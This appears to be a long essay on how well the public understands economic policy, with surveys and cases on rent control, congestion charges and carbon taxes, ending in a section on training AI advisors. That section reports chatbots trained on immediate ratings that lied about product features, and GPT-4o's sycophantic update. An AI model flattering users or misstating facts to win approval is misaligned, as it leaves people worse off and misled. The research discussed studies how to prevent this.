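Political party was by far the best predictor of the answers, with Republicans more favourable to tariffs and Democrats less so. The 91 respondents with economics degrees were more likely than those with no training in economics to call tariffs justified and to accept higher prices. This is the opposite of what one would expect if support for tariffs came mainly from ignorance, though with so few graduates the result is suggestive at best.

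Schaefer and Davidson conclude that many Americans know tariffs raise costs and support them anyway. Their results are weak evidence for this, because none of the statements they report tests whether people expect tariffs to raise prices. Someone can agree that American goods are worth paying more for without knowing whether tariffs raise prices.

### Public debt and inflation

*Perceptions of Public Debt and Policy Expectations* (Bianchi, Dabla-Norris and Khalid, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a YouGov survey of 27,202 people in 13 countries from April and May 2024. Respondents tended to underestimate their government's debt in the six countries where it exceeded a year's national income: Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. About half of all respondents gave no figure.

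Many people also struggled with budget arithmetic. A deficit is the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year, so it rises and falls with spending if nothing else changes. While 58% recognised that higher spending increases a deficit, only 42% recognised that lower spending reduces one. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two versions of the question, so the gap comes from the wording. A survey that used only one version would have given a misleading picture of how much people understand.

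72% of respondents said their country's debt was somewhat or very high. Those who called it "very high" and gave a figure put it at a median of 75% of national income. Many people are therefore wrong about the number but broadly right that the debt is large. Correcting the number might do little to change their view of whether the government should borrow more.

Beliefs about inflation bear more directly on policy. In an American survey that Stantcheva describes, only about 20% supported raising interest rates to fight inflation, and many thought that higher rates make it worse. Central banks raise rates because expensive borrowing reduces spending, which slows price rises. The mistake is easy to understand, because a household with a variable-rate mortgage first notices a larger monthly payment. Respondents preferred measures aimed at companies, and freezing the prices of essential goods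 had support in both parties.

### Comparisons with economists and officials

Caplan based much of his case on the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy*, in which about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions in 1996. In many questions, respondents rated a possible cause, such as high spending on foreign aid or companies sending jobs overseas, as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason that the economy was not doing better. The public gave such causes far more weight than economists did.

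Economists are richer than most people and have safer jobs, so self-interest might explain why they disagree with the public. Caplan used a regression to estimate what members of the public would say if they had an economist's education but kept their own income, job security and politics. The estimated answers were closer to economists' answers than to the public's actual ones. Like the simulations by Bartels and Althaus, this estimate could be confounded, because people who choose to study economics may already think differently from others.

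The questions also make it hard to say who was right. No statistic separates a "major" reason for slow growth from a "minor" one, and a person's answer may depend on whose economic problems they have in mind. The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement between economists and the public than of how many people hold false beliefs.

*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared how 743 American state and local officials, three-quarters of them elected, and 2,000 members of the public answered factual questions in early 2017. It also included two questions put to smaller samples. Officials scored 0.09 to 0.16 higher on average than the public on each of the eight questions, on a scale from 0 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate).

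Only three of the questions were about the economy or public finances:

| Question | Public | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| National unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Share of federal income tax that the richest 1% pay | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Whether the federal government spends more on health care or the military | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Officials knew the unemployment rate well but scored poorly on taxes and spending. Despite their greater accuracy, Republican and Democratic officials disagreed about the facts roughly as much as ordinary members of their parties did. An advisor would therefore need to check ministers' beliefs as well as voters'. The study measured knowledge of current facts, and officials may be better or worse at predicting what a new policy would do.

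Officials can also learn. In Grossmann's interview, Elmendorf says that mayors of larger American cities, surveyed repeatedly over several years, have become much less sceptical that new market-rate housing lowers prices. Many mentioned housing, unprompted, when asked what they had changed their minds about.

### Evolved intuitions about exchange

In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argue that some beliefs about the economy feel obviously true because news about a modern economy triggers automatic responses that evolved to manage cooperation in small groups. People in those groups needed to notice cheats, choose fair partners, keep track of who owned what, and compete with rival groups.

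International trade, for example, resembles a contest between groups, so a foreign country's gain looks like a loss at home. The theory can also explain why people hold beliefs that seem to conflict. *How People Think about the Economy* (Boyer, 2021), which reprints the article, gives the example of unemployment benefits. The same person may see them as fair insurance against bad luck, because of an instinct to share risk, and as a reward for laziness, because of an instinct to detect cheats.

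The theory seems to fit housing well. Tenants often deal with a landlord in person, and a landlord who raises the rent can look like a partner who has broken a fair bargain. The supply of homes across a region isn't something tenants deal with in person, and nothing in the life of a small group of foragers resembles it. That would explain why people hold firm views about landlords but unstable views about housing supply.

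The journal published 32 commentaries on the article. One objection was that different combinations of evolved instincts can explain the same belief equally well, which makes the theory hard to test. Other commentators thought that a concern for fairness was enough to explain these beliefs, or gave more weight to political leaders or everyday experience. One questioned whether people hold folk-economic beliefs at all, and the unstable answers about housing supply support that doubt.

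The survey results are also hard to explain by instinct alone. The shortage of new cars was as impersonal as a shortage of homes and gave people plenty of chances to blame greedy dealers, but at least 86% of respondents predicted its effect correctly. Recent experience apparently overcame any instincts they had. Americans also disagree about tariffs mostly along party lines, which an instinct common to all humans cannot explain without politics.

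Nyhan (2021) gives politics a larger role in *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions*. He argues that many of the most damaging false beliefs arise where people have little reason to be accurate and a strong wish to agree with their own group. This fits beliefs about tariffs better than beliefs about housing, because large majorities of both parties support price controls on housing.

### Overlooking how other people will respond

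People may also judge a policy by its immediate effect and overlook its equilibrium effects. Most households in the invented city, for example, ignored how landlords would respond to the rent cap.

This mistake can turn people against a good policy. For example, in a hypothetical game, two players each decide whether to contribute to a shared project or hold back. A proposed tax would take £4 from anyone who holds back and £1 from anyone who contributes.

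| One player's choice | Other player's choice | First player earns without tax | First player earns with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contribute | £8 | £7 |
| Contribute | Hold back | £2 | £1 |
| Hold back | Contribute | £10 | £6 |
| Hold back | Hold back | £4 | £0 |

Without the tax, each player earns more by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and earn £4. With the tax, each earns more by contributing, so both contribute and earn £7. The tax makes both players better off even though it lowers the payment in every row. A player who expects the other to keep holding back will think the tax cuts her earnings from £4 to £1 at best, and will vote against it.

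In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016) tested in a laboratory how people vote on policies that change others' behaviour. Most participants voted against policies that imposed direct costs but would have helped everyone cooperate, and they supported policies that brought direct benefits but destroyed cooperation. Participants consistently underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and the researchers showed that this mistake was one cause of their votes.

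A more recent experiment, reported in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), suggests that policy design can reduce the problem. Participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have improved their welfare. When the reform was a tax on harmful behaviour, only 27.5% supported it. The experiment also tested "priority policies", whose incentives make a reform attractive even to voters who underestimate how others will respond. Adding these incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7%, and a policy that relied entirely on them received 70%. Participants who underestimated others' responses accounted for most of the difference. An advisor might therefore find a version of a good policy that people would approve even if their beliefs remained mistaken.

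These experiments used abstract games with known payoffs, so the researchers could identify mistakes with certainty. Nobody can be as certain about a real tax or rent cap, and a voter who doubts that a reform will change behaviour much is sometimes right.

### When a belief counts as false

Answers about the level of public debt are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare them with published statistics. A prediction about a policy is harder to check because it needs a defined outcome, place and period, along with evidence that clearly favours one answer. For example, "More homes won't make housing cheaper" is false of average rents across a region after a large building boom, but it may be true of one street next year.

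Agreement among economists can help settle a forecast, but it can also change. In a survey published in 1979, about nine in ten American economists agreed that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. After New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared its fast-food restaurants with those across the border in Pennsylvania, and in 1994 they reported no fall in employment. Other economists disputed the result, and research on the question grew rapidly. By 2013 a panel of leading American economists was almost evenly divided on whether a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

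In 1980, an advisor that followed the expert consensus would have considered someone misinformed for expecting a modest minimum wage to eliminate few jobs. That person might have had poor reasons for the belief, but it has held up better than the experts' confidence. The old view has not disappeared, since a large enough increase would surely eliminate jobs, and economists still disagree about how large that is. A careful advisor would report a range of likely effects and explain how they depend on the size of the increase.

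Many policy disagreements are not mainly about forecasts. Stantcheva finds that views about fairness and the benefits of redistribution are among the strongest influences on Americans' views of taxes. In her surveys, 69% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans considered income inequality a serious issue, while 10% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans thought that high earners are generally entitled to keep most of their income. A video about the economic costs of taxation had little effect on people's views, but videos explaining who gains and who loses increased support for progressive taxes.

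A person can also hold conflicting views about fairness. Majorities in both parties thought it unfair for children to start life with more because their parents are rich, but many people also thought parents should be free to leave their wealth untaxed. When Stantcheva made them choose, about half of Democrats and 70% of Republicans sided with the parents. An advisor can point out the conflict, but neither choice is a factual error.

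Boyer and Petersen decline to classify folk-economic beliefs as true or false, partly because people disagree about what an economy is for. That makes sense for psychologists explaining why a belief spreads. But an advisor has to predict what a policy will do, and some common beliefs are clear enough to judge.

| Common belief | Can an advisor call it false? |
|---|---|
| In a high-debt country, government debt is well below a year's national income | Yes, published figures settle it |
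| Cutting spending does not reduce a deficit, other things being equal | Yes, by arithmetic |
| A large increase in homes across a region will not lower prices or rents | Yes, though many people hold the belief only loosely |
| Raising interest rates makes inflation worse | Yes, as a claim about the usual overall effect |
| Free trade agreements raise consumer prices | Usually, though the effect on a particular product may differ |
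| Foreign competition does lasting harm to some workers and towns | No, there is good evidence for it |
| A modest minimum wage costs few jobs | No, economists disagree |
| Supporting American producers is worth paying more for | No, this is largely a value judgement |

Rent control belongs on more than one line of this table because its supporters may believe several things at once. Elmendorf and colleagues cite a survey in which only 2% of economists agreed that capping rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off, while 74% disagreed. That is a strong reason to doubt that a cap would help the average household. But a tenant who expects it to keep her own rent down may well be right, as long as she doesn't move. If she also thinks that landlords don't deserve a large increase, an economic forecast cannot prove her wrong.

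## What happened when governments followed or overrode public opinion

Governments have sometimes introduced the rent controls and price freezes voters asked for, and sometimes charged drivers or taxed fuel when large majorities objected. These cases show who gained, who lost, and whether the policy lasted.

### San Francisco extends rent control

In November 1994, San Francisco voters narrowly approved a ballot measure extending rent control to pre-1980 apartment buildings with four units or fewer. Larger buildings of that age already had it. Small buildings from 1980 onwards stayed exempt, so Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2018) could compare tenants and landlords on either side of the cut-off in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*.

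The measure did much of what its supporters wanted. Five to ten years later, 18% of tenants in the exempt buildings still lived at their 1994 address. Tenants who had gained rent control were 3.5 percentage points more likely to still live at theirs, and 4.5 points more likely to still live in San Francisco. The effects were larger for older people and for those who had already lived in their homes for several years.

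Landlords then found ways to avoid the law. They were 8 percentage points more likely to turn a newly controlled building into condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership, and some demolished old buildings and built new ones, which were exempt. The number of renters in the affected buildings fell by 15% of its 1994 level, relative to the exempt buildings. The replacement housing attracted people with incomes at least 18% higher.

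In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Diamond and colleagues used a model of how people choose neighbourhoods to estimate these effects in dollars. Tenants who gained rent control benefited by $2,300 to $6,600 per person each year from 1995 to 2012, or $2.9 billion in total. But the lost supply raised rents across the city by 5.1%, which cost tenants $2.9 billion. People already living in San Francisco bore 58% of that cost, so they gained about $1.2 billion overall, while people who arrived later lost about the same amount. The 5.1% is an estimate from the model, so these totals are less certain than the figures on who moved.

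An informed tenant could have voted for the measure in 1994, because much of its cost would fall on future residents, who had no vote. Public endorsement and expected outcomes would therefore still have conflicted if people's beliefs had been corrected. An advisor adding up everyone's gains and losses would have counted the future residents and the landlords as well. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the government could instead insure tenants against large rent increases. That would give existing tenants some of the security they valued without giving landlords a reason to stop renting out their properties.

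### St. Paul passes a strict cap and then loosens it

In November 2021, voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, voted 53% to 47% to limit annual rent increases to 3%. *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2022) describes the law as possibly the strictest rent law in the country. The limit did not rise with inflation, landlords could not reset the rent when a tenant left, and new buildings were not exempt.

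Forecasts made at the time depended heavily on such details. Days before the vote, the Center of the American Experiment, a conservative think tank, warned in *Rent control will make housing problems worse, not better* that recent rent control laws elsewhere had reduced the quantity and quality of housing. The *Minneapolis Rent Stabilization Study*, from CURA at the University of Minnesota, had examined milder caps for neighbouring Minneapolis. It found that a cap equal to inflation would have given the owners of a typical older building about the same returns as they earned from average rent increases after 2009. It also found that the most common exemption in American rent laws was for new construction. A voter who had read the study could reasonably have supported rent control while opposing the version on St. Paul's ballot.

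Ahern and Giacoletti compared property sales in St. Paul with sales in adjacent cities up to January 2022. They estimate that the rent control vote reduced property values by 6% to 7%, or about $1.6 billion. They also used the losses to estimate how much wealth had moved from landlords to tenants. Where tenants had above-median incomes and landlords below-median incomes, properties lost 8.5% of their value. Where tenants were poorer and landlords richer, the loss was 0.9%. The law was supposed to help low-income renters, so on this evidence it was badly targeted. Outside economists told the Star Tribune that the methods looked sound but the study period was short (*St. Paul's rent control vote caused lag in housing sales prices*).

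Construction fell too. The cap probably discouraged building, but nobody has measured by how much. Hembre, Starling and Xu (2026) report in *Housing policies in Saint Paul yield mixed results, data and developers say* that the city issued permits for more than 2,000 homes in both 2020 and 2021, about 1,200 in each of the next two years, 404 in 2024 and 357 in 2025. Developers told them that investors had become reluctant to put money into the city. But the steepest fall came after January 2023, by which time the city had given new buildings a 20-year exemption from the cap. Permits in Minneapolis, which has no rent control, fell 90% from their peak, according to Axios' *St. Paul's rent control policy faces another rollback* (2025). Interest rates and building costs had also risen everywhere.

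The effect on rents is no clearer. Rents fell 10% after inflation between October 2020 and March 2026, but the fall began a year before the vote, and rents across the whole metropolitan area were flat.

In May 2025, the St. Paul city council permanently exempted all new construction from rent control. The exemption's lead author, council member Saura Jost, had canvassed for the cap in 2021 because she wanted to keep renters in their homes, according to Twin Cities Business' *St. Paul’s Rent Control Relaxed In Response to Development Downturn*. She seems to have the same goal but now expects the cap to have different effects. Building has since restarted on a large site where developers had stopped work after the 2021 vote. One tenant told CBS News that she felt "betrayed". The council dropped the part of the cap most likely to deter builders but kept it on most existing rental homes, where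 it protects sitting tenants.

### Price controls on petrol and their hidden costs

In August 1971, President Richard Nixon froze American wages and prices for 90 days. Polls found that large majorities supported the freeze, but the economist Milton Friedman predicted that it would fail. The government had lifted most of its controls by 1974 but kept those on oil and petrol. After Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States, a survey by the American Automobile Association in February 1974 found that about a fifth of filling stations had no petrol at all. Drivers spent time queuing at other stations.

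The embargo would have hurt drivers whatever the government did. But the controls kept prices too low to bring demand down to the smaller supply, and federal rules allocated fuel based on each area's past use, even if people had since changed where they drove. Much of the harm to drivers therefore didn't show up in the pump price.

Rent control can similarly hide costs through poor maintenance. Massachusetts voters abolished it statewide in 1994, although majorities in the three cities that still had it voted to keep it. Diamond and colleagues cite research finding that maintenance and the supply of rental homes improved around Boston afterwards. They caution that ending rent control is not simply the reverse of introducing it, because landlords have already taken many buildings out of the system by then.

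### Stockholm tries a congestion charge before voting on it

Stockholm's mayor promised before the 2002 election that drivers would pay no road tolls during the next term. Her party, the Social Democrats, then needed the Green Party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a trial of congestion charging in return. Breaking the promise made congestion charging even less popular. Opponents called for a referendum, expecting to win, but the authorities scheduled it for after the trial.

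Stockholm's congestion charge trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a line around the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that the city had aimed to cut traffic across the line by 10% to 15%, but traffic fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. In September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Some surrounding municipalities also held votes, which had no legal force. These municipalities were not typical, because votes took place only where polls already showed opposition. Still, including them would have produced a majority against the charge, so the result depended on whose votes were counted.

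*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) combines six surveys that asked people how they would vote. The table leaves out people who answered "don't know".

| Year | Stage | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge made permanent | 65% |
| 2011 | Four years later | 68% |

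The experts forecast the effects well. A standard transport model predicted that traffic during charging hours would fall by 16%, and the comparable actual fall was 20%. Drivers were much worse at judging their own behaviour. Even during the trial, the changes they reported implied that private car trips had fallen by only 5% to 10%, when the real drop was about 30%.

Eliasson finds that only a small part of the rise in support came from people seeing the benefits and correcting their beliefs. The share who thought the charge reduced congestion rose a little in 2006 and fell back to roughly its 2004 level by 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%.

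Eliasson offers several other explanations. People tend to resist change and defend whatever they have become used to. Some had feared that trains would be crowded and the technology would fail, but neither happened. Politicians and newspapers also stopped treating the charge as a toll and began to treat it as an environmental measure, which most Swedes liked. Many people forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13% said so about the same period.

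This case is difficult for all three targets. An advisor following public endorsement in 2005 would have rejected a charge that two-thirds of people later supported. Informing people about traffic might not have helped much, because their beliefs about traffic barely changed. An advisor following expected outcomes would have predicted the effect on traffic correctly, but would still have had to decide whether to value the results by people's attitudes before or after the charge.

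The timing of the vote may have mattered as much as the policy. Edinburgh held its referendum before any congestion charge began, and a clear majority rejected the charge, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*.

### New York lowers its charge and starts without a referendum

New York's state legislature approved a congestion charge for Manhattan in 2019. In April 2024, a Siena College poll found 63% of the state's voters against the plan and 25% in favour. Governor Kathy Hochul paused it that June, weeks before a $15 toll was due to begin. She brought it back at $9 after that year's presidential election, and charging began in January 2025.

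In the toll's first year, about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone than would have been expected without it, according to the transport authority that runs it. Opposition also softened. In March 2025, Siena found that about 40% of New York State voters wanted to end the toll and 33% wanted to keep it, while in New York City more people wanted to keep it than end it. Siena's question differed from the one in the earlier poll, so the two are only roughly comparable, and neither found support close to the majority Stockholm eventually reached.

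The politics were also different. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, argues that Governor Hochul paused the toll because Donald Trump had made it controversial, and became its most visible champion after he attacked it again. By the toll's first anniversary, she was celebrating it. Some New Yorkers may have warmed to the toll because Trump opposed it rather than because of its effect on traffic. The lower price probably helped the toll survive, but it reduced traffic less than the higher price would have.

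### France halts its carbon tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, raised it in steps to €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2018, and planned to reach €86.20 in 2022. In November 2018, protesters in yellow vests began blocking roads across the country, at first over fuel taxes, and polls showed that most people sympathised with them. The government cancelled the next increase within weeks, and the rate stayed at €44.60.

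In early 2019, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in France on a possible carbon tax increase, with the revenue returned equally to all adults. Because richer households tend to spend more on fuel, the economists calculated that about 70% of households would receive more than they paid, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain. About 70% rejected the policy and 10% accepted it. Respondents also tended to think, wrongly, that it would hurt the poor most. When given an estimate for a household like theirs, opponents mostly dismissed it if it showed a gain but believed it if it showed a loss.

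This is strong evidence that false beliefs can defeat a policy that would leave most people better off, but it doesn't show that the protesters were wrong about the tax they actually faced. That tax didn't include an equal payment to every adult, and most of its revenue went into the general budget. Families on modest incomes that drove long distances to work could expect to lose money from it, and many did.

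The French government's planned increases might have looked good in a forecast that assumed they would all happen. But a good forecast accounts for the public's reaction, because a government may repeal a policy that people hate before it has done much good. Suppose an ambitious tax has a 40% chance of lasting, and would be worth £100 million if it lasted but cost £30 million if it were abandoned. Its expected value is £22 million (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30). A milder tax with a 90% chance of lasting, worth £50 million if it lasts and costing £10 million if it is abandoned, has an expected value of £44 million. An advisor that cares only about outcomes should recommend the milder tax.

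Current polls are a poor guide to those chances, however. Stockholm's congestion charge had 34% support in 2005 and looked likely to fail. The advisor needs a forecast of support after people have lived with the policy. That support depends on how soon they see benefits, who receives the revenue, and whether they trust the government to keep its word.

### Canadian fishers and the collapse of the cod

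Experts can also be wrong about something that ordinary people see clearly. During the 1980s, Canadian government scientists believed that the cod off Newfoundland were recovering from earlier overfishing, and the government set generous quotas on their advice. The scientists relied partly on how much fish the big offshore trawlers caught per hour of work. But trawler crews got better at finding the remaining dense shoals, so their catches stayed high while the total number of fish fell.

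Fishers with small boats near the coast noticed that fewer and smaller cod were reaching them. They warned that the government was overestimating the stock, and in 1986 their association published a review in which independent biologists agreed. The government's scientists accepted in 1989 that their estimates had been much too high. In July 1992, the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

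The small-boat fishers had information that should have been in the forecast. They also competed with the trawlers for fish, so the scientists had some reason to treat their complaints with caution. The sensible response was to check the evidence from the fishers' catches rather than simply accept or ignore their opinion.

Following public opinion might not have saved the cod, because many people in Newfoundland worked on trawlers or in fish-processing plants and wanted high quotas. When the scientists recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, ministers set it at 235,000, largely to protect jobs. The scientists' earlier mistake did great damage, and so did the ministers' reluctance to act after the scientists corrected it.

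### Why late benefits can make false beliefs stronger

Voters can make up for not understanding policy by voting on whether life has improved, but only if a policy's results arrive before the election. *On the optimality of policy choices in the face of biased beliefs* (Seixas and Lourenço, 2024) models what happens when the results arrive after it.

In their model, a politician in office chooses between a good policy, a bad one, or any mixture of the two. The bad policy brings benefits now and harm after the next election, while the good policy does the reverse and is better overall. Most voters wrongly think the bad policy is better. They also take the present state of the economy as a sign of how competent the government is. The politician's chance of re-election is

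Q = ½ + (f + v)(2β − 1),

where β is the share of the bad policy in the mixture, from 0 to 1. The number f measures how strongly voters' false beliefs favour the bad policy, and v measures how strongly they reward good conditions at the time of the vote.

Seixas and Lourenço adapted this from an earlier model by Bischoff and Siemers, in which the results of a policy show up before voters judge the party responsible. There, the bad policy makes its party look incompetent, so v works against f. In a simplified comparison, the term f + v then becomes f − v. With invented values of f = 0.03 and v = 0.05, the chances of re-election are:

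| | Results arrive before the vote | Results arrive after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | 52% | 42% |
| Bad policy | 48% | 58% |

In both columns, voters hold a false belief about the policies and judge the government by the effects they see. This judgment outweighs the false belief when results come early but reinforces it when they come late, because voters then see the temporary costs of the good policy and the temporary benefits of the bad one.

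A politician who cares only about holding office therefore always picks the bad policy when results come late. The model also allows for politicians who care whether their policies work. Let m be the weight they put on that, from 0 to 1, and let Z be the value of holding office. B is the satisfaction they get now from the bad policy, G is the satisfaction they would get next term from the good one, and δ is how much they value next term compared with this one. They choose the purely good policy if

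δmG(½ − 3(f + v)) ≥ mB + 2δ(1 − m)Z(f + v).

With the same f and v as before, a politician who cares only about results (m = 1) and values both terms equally (δ = 1) chooses the purely good policy only if G is at least 3.8 times B. The threshold is this high because she enjoys the later success only if she is still in office, and the good policy makes that less likely. If f + v is one-sixth or more, the left side is zero or negative, and no politician in the model chooses the purely good policy, however much she cares about results.

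In the model, politicians with a built-in electoral advantage choose better policies because they can lose some votes and still win. Barring politicians from re-election unless their policies meet a minimum standard can also help, but it can backfire because a politician who finds the standard too demanding may give up on re-election and choose the purely bad policy.

The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. It assumes that voters are wrong and do not learn before the election, and that politicians take no satisfaction in successes that come after they leave office. But it helps explain why experience changed voters' minds in Stockholm, where drivers saw emptier roads within weeks and voted eight months later. Housing is a harder case. A rent cap helps sitting tenants at once, while landlords withdraw homes over many years. New building brings noise and construction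 traffic before it lowers rents.

### Why these cases cannot settle how often the public is wrong

These cases show what can happen but not how often, because researchers and journalists pick cases where something striking happened or the data are unusually good. Suppose governments adopt 100 popular policies and 10 fail badly. If 8 of those failures become famous but only 9 of the other 90 policies do, then 8 of the 17 famous cases, nearly half, will be failures, although the true rate is one in ten. The same applies to policies that governments impose against public opinion. Stockholm's charge, for example, became famous partly because it overcame so much hostility.

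Cases in which the public and the forecasters agreed rarely attract attention, and policies that voters blocked have no results to study. For example, nobody knows whether Edinburgh residents would have come to like the congestion charge they voted down.

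## What training on approval and training on outcomes do to an advisor

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was 34% just before the trial and 68% six years later. An advisor trained on the earlier opinions would learn to oppose the charge, while one trained on the later opinions would learn to recommend it. People formed those opinions without the advisor's influence, but when they rate a memo the advisor wrote, the memo can change the beliefs they use to judge it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, so an advisor can learn to earn better ratings by finding a better policy or by making the same policy sound better.

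### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem by separating two ways of valuing advice. In a simplified version of its definitions, m is a memo, x(m) is the option a reader chooses after reading it, and b(m) is what the reader then believes. As before, V(x, q) is the reader's expected value from option x under the probabilities q.

- Foresight value: F(m) = V(x(m), b(m))
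- Hindsight value: H(m) = V(x(m), w)

Here w stands for the probabilities in a simulator, a model that generates the consequences of the reader's choice without taking the memo as input. Foresight value is what the reader expects to get, based on beliefs the memo helped to form. Hindsight value is what the reader gets on average when the simulator simulates the consequences of the choice. In training, the rater sees a simulated consequence and then rates the advice.

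Suppose one household could choose the invented city's housing policy. An honest memo leads it to expect £400 a year from new building, so it chooses new building. A rosy memo leads it to expect £900 a year from the rent cap, so it chooses the cap. The rosy memo's foresight value is £900 and the honest memo's is £400, so training on foresight feedback teaches the advisor to raise false hopes. If the simulator uses the best forecast, the honest memo has a hindsight value of £400 and the rosy one −£100.

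The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. One that valued building at £250 and the cap at £50 would be badly wrong about both, but would still favour the honest memo. If its errors reversed the ranking, the advisor would learn to recommend the wrong policy. Even then, the advisor would gain nothing by promising more than was needed to persuade the household.

However, hindsight value does not reward honesty for its own sake. If a false promise persuaded the household to choose building, the hindsight value would still be £400. Developers would therefore need a separate rule against false statements, such as the one Kazeev and Phan propose.

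### Experiments with shopping advice

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Each shopper needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television screen, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the chatbot. In hindsight training, it also simulated what the shoppers discovered after buying.

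The researchers scored each shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1. They also converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the results for one small model, Llama-2-7b.

| Chatbot's training | Satisfaction | True utility |
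|---|---|---|
| Ratings given straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings given after simulated consequences | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | +0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, and that shoppers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did, while the hindsight-trained chatbot correctly said that none of the three had one. Training with the weaker simulator, which was the chatbot's own underlying model, still produced a positive result.

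The same pattern appeared with advice on restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied at the time but left them worse off, while hindsight training substantially improved true utility.

They then tried two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, who were given a requirement their purchase had to meet. Right after the conversation, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% with the second.

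The training also affected answers to questions unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model's average accuracy was 44%, compared with 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after hindsight training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the approval-trained models further and found that this kind of training systematically made them more indifferent to the truth.

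### Why policy is harder than shopping

The effects of a housing law take years to appear, so raters would depend on a simulator for nearly everything they saw, whereas a shopper can check whether a television has an 8K screen within minutes of opening the box. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from a limited view of the future shrinks exponentially as raters see further ahead, but that decline may be slow for policy. If each year counts for 95% as much as the one before, the years after the first five account for 77% of the total weight (0.95⁵), and those after the first 20 account for 36%.

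A shopper's choice decides what the shopper gets, but one voter's choice has almost no effect on which policy a city adopts. If a simulator changed only that one vote, the outcome would be nearly the same whatever the advisor's memo said, so the advisor would learn almost nothing from it. The simulator would have to model what would happen if everyone read the memo and voted.

Policies affect people who never rate the advice. San Francisco's extension of rent control helped sitting tenants, and they could truthfully have said so in hindsight, but people who arrived later bore much of the cost. Training an advisor on the tenants' hindsight judgments would teach it to recommend rent control. A developer who wanted the advisor to serve everyone would have to decide whose judgments to include and how much weight to give each group.

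People can also disagree about what happened and why. The shopping experiment had a table that listed each product's features, but no such table shows how much of the fall in construction in St. Paul came from its rent cap. Hindsight ratings can change for reasons that have little to do with results, as support for Stockholm's charge did.

The simulator's forecasts can still be wrong when the memo is hidden from it. A language model trained on ordinary people's writing about housing could repeat their mistakes about supply, and would then wrongly show raters that a rent cap worked. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage processes will need more sophisticated simulation.

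### Sycophancy in ordinary AI models

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

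The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy the ratings alone caused.

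More recent tests have measured sycophancy on political questions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items about 450 American policy questions. Some prompts also included the user's opinion, while others instead described a political group the user belonged to. A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, judged whether the answers were one-sided.

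| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |

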